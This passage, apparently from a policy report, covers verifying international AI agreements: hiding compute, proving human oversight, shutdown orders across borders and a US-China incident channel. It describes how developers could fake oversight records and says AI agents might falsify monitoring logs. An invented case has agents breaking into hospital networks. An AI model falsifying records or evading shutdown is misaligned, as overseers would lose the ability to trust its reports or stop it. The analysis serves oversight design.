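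Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, has a similar effect. Ten containers with 100 chips each have as much computing power as one site with 1,000. If slow connections between them halved the chips' efficiency, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 58 days instead of 29, a small delay in exchange for making every site inconspicuous. However, more sites require more deliveries and more people, so sales records and whistleblowers could still expose the project.

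*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause frontier AI development. As compute grows during the pause, a secret project would need less time to match the most advanced AI from before the pause, leaving other governments less time to respond. In the model, cheaper monitoring makes cooperation last longer, but not indefinitely.

### Evidence that people are in charge

Even a complete inventory of chips would not show whether anybody can understand and stop the systems running on them. No instrument can measure whether an engineer understands an alert, whereas weapons inspectors could tell some missiles apart by physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, by measuring the neutrons from their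 warheads.

Negotiators would have to turn the duty of oversight into statements that inspectors can test. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to do this for AI safety goals in general. For example, negotiators could replace the untestable statement "our engineers are in control" with "the engineer on duty at three in the morning can halt every agent within an hour".

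Staffing records would be the easiest evidence to collect. They could show how many people monitor a system, when they work, what training they have and whether they may stop it without asking a manager. A developer could fake adequate oversight by giving the title of overseer to people who do other jobs or who know that stopping a system would end their careers. Inspectors could compare the records with payroll and door-entry data, then choose overseers to interview privately.

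Records can show neglect more reliably than they can show careful oversight. One full-time reviewer cannot properly check 760 alerts in a week, even if the developer's log lists them all as checked. But a developer with four reviewers may still have hired people who cannot recognise a dangerous alert.

An intervention log records each alert, who reviewed it, how long they took and what they decided. Inspectors could misread even an honest log, because few interventions may mean either that a system is safe or that nobody is paying attention. OpenAI's entry for June 27 would have shown an alert, an investigation and a decision to continue, just as it would after a correct response to a false alarm. A dishonest developer could add trivial interventions or leave out embarrassing ones, and AI agents might falsify the underlying records without the developer's knowledge.

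Hashes could prevent some of this fraud. If the developer gave inspectors a hash of the log every evening, the hash would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but inspectors could later use it to tell whether anybody had rewritten the log. They could then pick old alerts at random, show the original evidence to a different expert and compare the two decisions. Neither check would detect an event the developer never recorded, so inspectors would also need raw data from the monitoring system.

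Witnessed shutdown drills provide stronger evidence because inspectors can see the AI agents stop and check that the chips' power use falls. A developer could still prepare its best staff for the visit, shut down a small demonstration system, or secretly keep another copy running elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore choose the system, date and time, and compare the result with the developer's declaration of where the model runs.

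Planted violations would test whether staff notice problems, but a few are not enough. A team that notices 70% of violations has a 34% chance of finding all of them if there are three, but a 3% chance if there are ten. Even a perfect score is weak evidence that staff would be willing to shut down a real system, because they may readily stop one in a test but hesitate when a shutdown would cost their employer millions.

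Resident inspectors might learn more about willingness by watching how managers treat people who raise concerns. METR's team at Anthropic is the closest existing example, although it works under an agreement with the company, not a treaty. China would probably need new rules to allow something similar. Technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company during development.

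A company could mislead resident inspectors by making important decisions in private conversations, or by giving them more documents than they can read. The inspectors may also come to sympathise with the people they see every day. Rotating inspectors regularly would reduce that problem, but each new team would need months to learn how the company works.

A developer can stage any one kind of evidence, but making every kind consistent is much harder. If a log records that an engineer paused a run at 3:10 a.m., the staffing record should show that engineer on duty, the power data should show a drop, and the engineer should be able to explain the decision. Inspectors who found a mismatch could ask for an explanation and then investigate the incident further before accusing anyone.

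Countries could also examine one another's regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common standards against money laundering and face peer review. For AI, peer reviewers would check whether a national regulator runs surprise drills and acts on failures. This would be less intrusive than sending foreign inspectors into every company, but would work badly if the regulator and the company were hiding the same project.

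### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Foreign inspectors could learn how to steal a model, copy a training method or disable a rival's systems in a war. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for several possible agreements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the study, says an ideal scheme would show that each side is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. The study concludes that workable approaches exist. This conclusion is more persuasive because, according to IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, the study deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

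Some information is safer to share than it first appears. A list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Model weights and training methods are more sensitive because a rival could use them immediately.

For these, Baker and colleagues suggest a computer cluster that both sides guard. The inspecting side would supply and operate the machines, while the inspected side would control the room and everything that left it. A developer's records would go in, and only a short result such as "pass" or "fail" would come out. Encryption could provide similar protection, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

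The inspection equipment could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Both sides could reduce the risk by using equipment with the same simple, published design and taking apart a random sample of it. Shavit also suggests removing the chips' data storage and sending the chips to a neutral site, so that foreign inspectors do not have to enter the data centre.

These methods suit questions with short answers, such as whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Oversight is harder to check without revealing secrets. To judge whether an engineer handled an alert correctly, an inspector has to see the alert, and perhaps the weakness that caused it. The developer could black out sensitive details, but it could hide its mistakes the same way. A neutral expert whom both governments accepted could check what the developer had removed. For interviews, Baker and colleagues suggest another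 compromise, in which a national verification office would hire citizens of third countries as interviewers.

Limited disclosure also makes violations harder to prove. If inspectors can report only that a site failed, the accused government will deny it, and other governments cannot judge who is right. Inspectors could seal the evidence at the site and let a small panel examine it if a dispute arose. The accused government could still refuse to let the panel see it, but other governments could reasonably treat the refusal as a violation.

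Shutdown drills offer the best balance between gathering evidence and protecting secrets, because inspectors can confirm that agents have stopped without learning how the model works. Governments could begin with commercial data centres that have no military customers. They are likely to resist even this limited access at military sites, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A state's companies could then pass every inspection while nobody outside its armed forces knew whether people could stop its military AI.

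## How national shutdown orders work across borders

Until governments agree on common rules and inspections, each has only its own law against a dangerous AI system, even one that runs abroad. For example, Australia's government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If the agent was running on servers in the United States, no Australian official could have ordered anyone there to switch it off. Australia could still have blocked the agent's traffic, asked OpenAI for help, or threatened the company's business in Australia.

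### How far an order reaches

Under international law, a state may often make rules about conduct abroad, for example when its own companies are responsible or when the conduct does serious harm at home. But it cannot enforce those rules on another state's territory without that state's consent. An international court stated this limit in the *Lotus* case in 1927, and the same limit applies to enforcing a shutdown order at a foreign data centre.

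A shutdown order works best against a domestic developer, because officials can fine the company and take its executives to court. The company will therefore normally obey, wherever its computers are. If an American developer runs a model on its own servers in Ireland, an engineer in California can stop it remotely. US law already treats control as more important than location when it comes to data. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US service providers to hand over data they control when a court issues a valid warrant, even if they store the data abroad.

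The host country's law may conflict with the order. If an Irish hospital depended on the model, an Irish court might tell the developer to keep it running. A 1996 EU "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions. It does not cover AI shutdowns, but European governments could extend the idea if American orders kept cutting off services their citizens need.

A foreign developer is harder to control, even if it sells to local customers. Officials can tell it to stop serving those customers, fine its local subsidiary and block its website. The EU's AI Act requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there before they offer a general-purpose model, which gives the Commission somebody to hold to account. But the heaviest penalty one country can impose is usually the loss of its market. A developer that earns 3% of its revenue in a country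 would probably leave rather than shut down its model worldwide.

Foreign cloud companies may have no local business for a government to threaten, but the United States has unusual influence over them because they want American chips. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. Washington could require companies to obey its shutdown orders as a condition of such licences. The threat of refusing a licence would weaken once the chips had arrived, and it would push data centres towards other suppliers. China's commerce ministry has already threatened countermeasures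 against the November rule.

A national shutdown order has no legal or practical force against a foreign developer with no customers, staff or money in the country, or against a foreign government's own project. It also cannot stop copies of an open-weight model from running on computers abroad. These limits affect the United States much less than any other country, because it has about 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. A country with no large data centres or developers could use a shutdown power mostly to block access to AI systems run from abroad.

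### Users in other countries

If a country shuts a model down only for domestic users, the model may still be able to attack them from abroad. A worldwide shutdown affects people in other countries who had no say in the decision, as the suspension of Fable 5 did in June. Those people may also have little recourse. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, so a foreign hospital would have to rely on whatever rights the shutdown law gave it. Congress could require officials to notify foreign customers and let them apply for an exemption.

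National officials may also act too rarely. In the earlier example, a $1 billion shutdown that would avert a $100 billion loss was worth ordering if the probability of the loss was above 1%. Suppose $90 billion of that loss would fall on other countries. An official who counts only the $10 billion at home will wait until the probability exceeds 10%. At the 9% probability in that example, the official would leave the system running, although stopping it would clearly be better for the world.

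### Does stopping alone hand the lead to rivals?

President Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins," using "super intelligence" as his name for AI (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Chinese models as the source of AI attacks and said the best defence was for American developers to stay at the frontier. On this view, a country that stops alone loses protection as well as sales.

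Whether a shutdown order helps foreign rivals depends on what it stops and for how long. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about a tenth of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimate the United States has over the nearest Chinese company. Even that overstates the loss, because the June order restricted two models and did not forbid Anthropic or its American competitors to develop others. The concern about rivals applies much more strongly to a pause in all frontier training, which would use up the whole lead if it lasted six months and nobody else joined.

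Emergency orders could still do lasting commercial damage. A foreign company that loses an American model overnight may choose a Chinese one next time. Clear limits on shutdown orders would therefore help American developers keep foreign customers.

A simple example can separate these effects. Countries A and B each have a risky AI system and decide whether to stop it. A running system earns its country $2 billion. If only one country stops, the other gains a further $1 billion from its lead, while the country that stopped loses $4 billion because it falls behind in both security and business. Each running system also causes expected harm to both countries, since its agents can attack across borders. The table shows A's results in billions of dollars at three levels of harm. B's results are symmetric, and all the figures are invented.

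| What the countries do | Harm of 2 per system | Harm of 5 per system | Harm of 8 per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A stops | −6 | −9 | −12 |
| Only B stops | +1 | −2 | −5 |
| Both continue | −2 | −8 | −14 |

When each system does $2 billion of harm, A does better by continuing whether or not B stops, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and each loses $2 billion, although both would have broken even by stopping. Either would lose even more by stopping alone. A promise from B to stop does not help, because A could gain $1 billion by continuing while B stops. An agreement would need a penalty for continuing that is larger than that gain.

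At $8 billion of harm, A should stop even if B continues and gains an advantage over it. A loses $12 billion by stopping alone, but it would lose $14 billion if both systems kept running.

Assurance matters most in the middle column, where A does better to stop if B stops and to continue if B continues. Let *q* be the probability that B will stop. On average, stopping is worth −9(1 − *q*) to A and continuing is worth −2*q* − 8(1 − *q*), so stopping is better when *q* is above one third. If the harm were $4 billion instead of $5 billion, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure that B will stop. Inspections and witnessed shutdown drills can give A enough confidence to stop, even if they are imperfect.

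Real governments don't know how much harm to expect, and they may disagree. If A believes the harm is $2 billion and B believes it is $5 billion, inspecting A will only confirm to B that A has not stopped. Evidence about the danger would help more, because it could change A's estimate. Governments also face such choices repeatedly, so each can make its next shutdown depend on what the other did last time. The example leaves out this repetition, so it may make cooperation look harder than it is.

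### What the United States and China want

In a statement to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the United States rejected a "globalist scheme of control" and favoured letting each country make its own rules. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who briefed the Council that month, warned of the risks of AI. Amodei has also called for coordination with China. Trump repeated the US position in November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and any rules that would destroy AI's potential.

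Frudd reports that Trump also told Fox News that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The two statements are compatible if each country writes its own rules and compares them with the other's. That would suit the United States, which can regulate most frontier developers at home, but it would do little for Australia, which cannot use its own rules to stop a server in California.

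In September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether talks with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the White House that month, Xi called for the development of AI to remain "always under human control", as AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. China's position is more favourable to international rules than the American one, but a larger role for the UN would fall far short of letting a UN official stop a Chinese model.

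### The US-China incident channel

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and another exchange by November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

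The governments left most of the details open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked how they would define an incident and "who sits at each end". *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, gives a more detailed agenda. An unnamed person connected with the Chinese negotiating side told the account only that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account itself proposes that they first agree on grades of risk and on what counts as a serious loss of control, and then settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. Common grades would address the problem, shown in the payoff example, of two countries estimating the harm differently.

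American experts disagree about when a government should use the channel. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggested to VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's. The lower threshold is more useful because it allows a warning before a hospital shuts down, but the two governments would need technical staff to sort through the extra reports.

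Triolo also pointed out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law for frontier AI, so the information it could share through the channel would depend partly on what developers chose to disclose. State Senator Jerry McNerney told the Chinese account that California could move first and build trust. California can share reports and methods, but the US Constitution prohibits states from making a treaty with China.

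The channel may be most useful for preventing mistaken retaliation. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche asks how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that agents inside its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. A claim that it was an accident is weak evidence, since an attacker would say the same. The claim is more convincing if the sender says when it will stop the agents and the victim sees the attack end at that time. The sender therefore needs a way to shut the agents down, and a shutdown order if the developer hesitates.

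Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only a more general remark by Xi, that AI must always remain under human control.

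TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations are major and how much a person must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warned VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons also lacks these details.

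The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed their next exchange on AI for November 27. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or what it produced. On November 24, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the talks should move on to what developers must do before they release a system. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

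### Three countries and one open-weight model

An invented case shows how different arrangements would work. A developer in country A publishes an open-weight model. A small security company in country B uses it to build 600 agents that test websites for weaknesses. The company runs 400 of them on rented servers in B and 200 on rented servers in country C. At midnight the agents begin breaking into hospital networks in A. At six in the morning, staff at one hospital find they cannot open patient records. By noon they have traced the attack to two cloud companies, one in B and one in C.

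Suppose first that each country has only its own law. Officials in A can issue the developer a shutdown order within an hour, but the developer cannot reach the copies in B and C. It can stop offering the model for download, but that won't stop the agents already running. A can also tell its internet providers to block the agents' addresses, which will help until the agents find new ones.

After that, A has to ask for help. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, keep a contact point open day and night. These contacts can help preserve evidence and trace suspects, but the convention does not oblige a country to stop an AI agent. A law in B like the AI Kill Switch Act would not help much, because the security company is far too small to be covered. The cloud company in B might well close the account under its own terms of service by six in the evening.

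C has no shutdown law, and the cloud company there ignores messages from foreign police. A formal request for legal help could take far too long. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. The 200 agents in C are still running the next day, and if they can rent more servers, they may replace the 400 that stopped.

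Now suppose the three countries have agreed to recognise one another's shutdown orders. The EU already does something similar with terrorist content. An authority in one member state can order a hosting company in another to remove it within an hour, and the authority in the company's own country then has 72 hours to check the order for serious errors. Under the same procedure, both cloud companies would have to stop the agents within an hour of receiving A's orders.

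This is four hours faster in B, and it might be months faster in C. But A could mistakenly stop innocent customers in B before anyone there had seen the evidence. Recognition also speeds up only the response, so the hospital would still have discovered the attack at six and needed until noon to trace it. Copies of the model in a country outside the arrangement would keep running.

A treaty on human oversight could help earlier. It would require B to ensure that the security company had someone on duty who could understand and stop its agents. If that person noticed the attack at half past midnight, they could halt all 600 agents in B and C within minutes, because the company runs both groups. The hospital might then never lose access to its records.

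If nobody at the company noticed, the treaty's emergency duty would apply. A would send its evidence at noon, and B and C would have to stop the agents or explain in writing why not. With a four-hour limit, they would have to do so by 4 p.m. The agents would stop later than under mutual recognition because officials in B and C would check the evidence first. A treaty could combine the two by having countries recognize short pauses immediately and decide for themselves on anything longer.

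The treaty might cover only models above a compute threshold, and the model in this case could fall below it. If criminals ran the agents, they would not employ an overseer, so stopping the agents would depend on the cloud companies and the officials who could order those companies to act. Under all three arrangements, people who had already downloaded the model could still run it.

| Approach | Who has to agree | What it can stop | Timing in the invented case | Main weakness |
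|---|---|---|---|---|
| National orders alone | One government | Systems run by domestic companies, and servers at home | About 18 hours in B, perhaps months in C | Depends on goodwill abroad |
| Incident channel | Two or more governments | Nothing directly, but it can prompt a national order | Depends on each government's response | A warning does not oblige anyone to act |
| Mutual recognition of orders | Every country that would enforce them | Servers in all participating countries | About 14 hours in both countries | One country's mistake or abuse affects the others |
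| Oversight treaty | Every member | Covered systems in all member countries | Under an hour if the overseer notices, otherwise about 16 hours | Slow to negotiate, and members may not comply |

### How national powers could enforce an international duty

Members of a treaty would have to carry it out through their own shutdown laws, because a treaty does not give anyone access to a server. Those laws would need a wider scope than the American bills. They would have to allow a notice from another member, backed by technical evidence, to trigger a shutdown order. They would also have to give officials power over cloud companies and small operators, since in the invented case the cloud companies and operators control the agents, rather than the developer.

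Shipping offers a precedent. Under several maritime conventions, a country's inspectors can board a foreign ship in one of its ports and detain it if it is dangerously below international standards. They do not need permission from the country where the ship is registered. A country that hosts a data centre could apply an AI treaty in the same way, by stopping a dangerous system on its territory regardless of who developed it.

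A treaty would also make it harder for the host country to do nothing. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about what this requires when the danger is a computer program. A treaty could settle this by setting a deadline for a response. If the host country missed it, the country would be in breach, and other members could restrict its access to chips or markets.

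National courts may refuse to enforce an international decision that rests on secret evidence. After the UN Security Council put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a sanctions list, the EU froze his money. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze because he had not had a fair chance to answer the case against him. A company whose system was stopped at a foreign government's request could make the same complaint. The requesting government would therefore have to send evidence that the other country's judges could examine, even if a short first pause took effect before they had read it.
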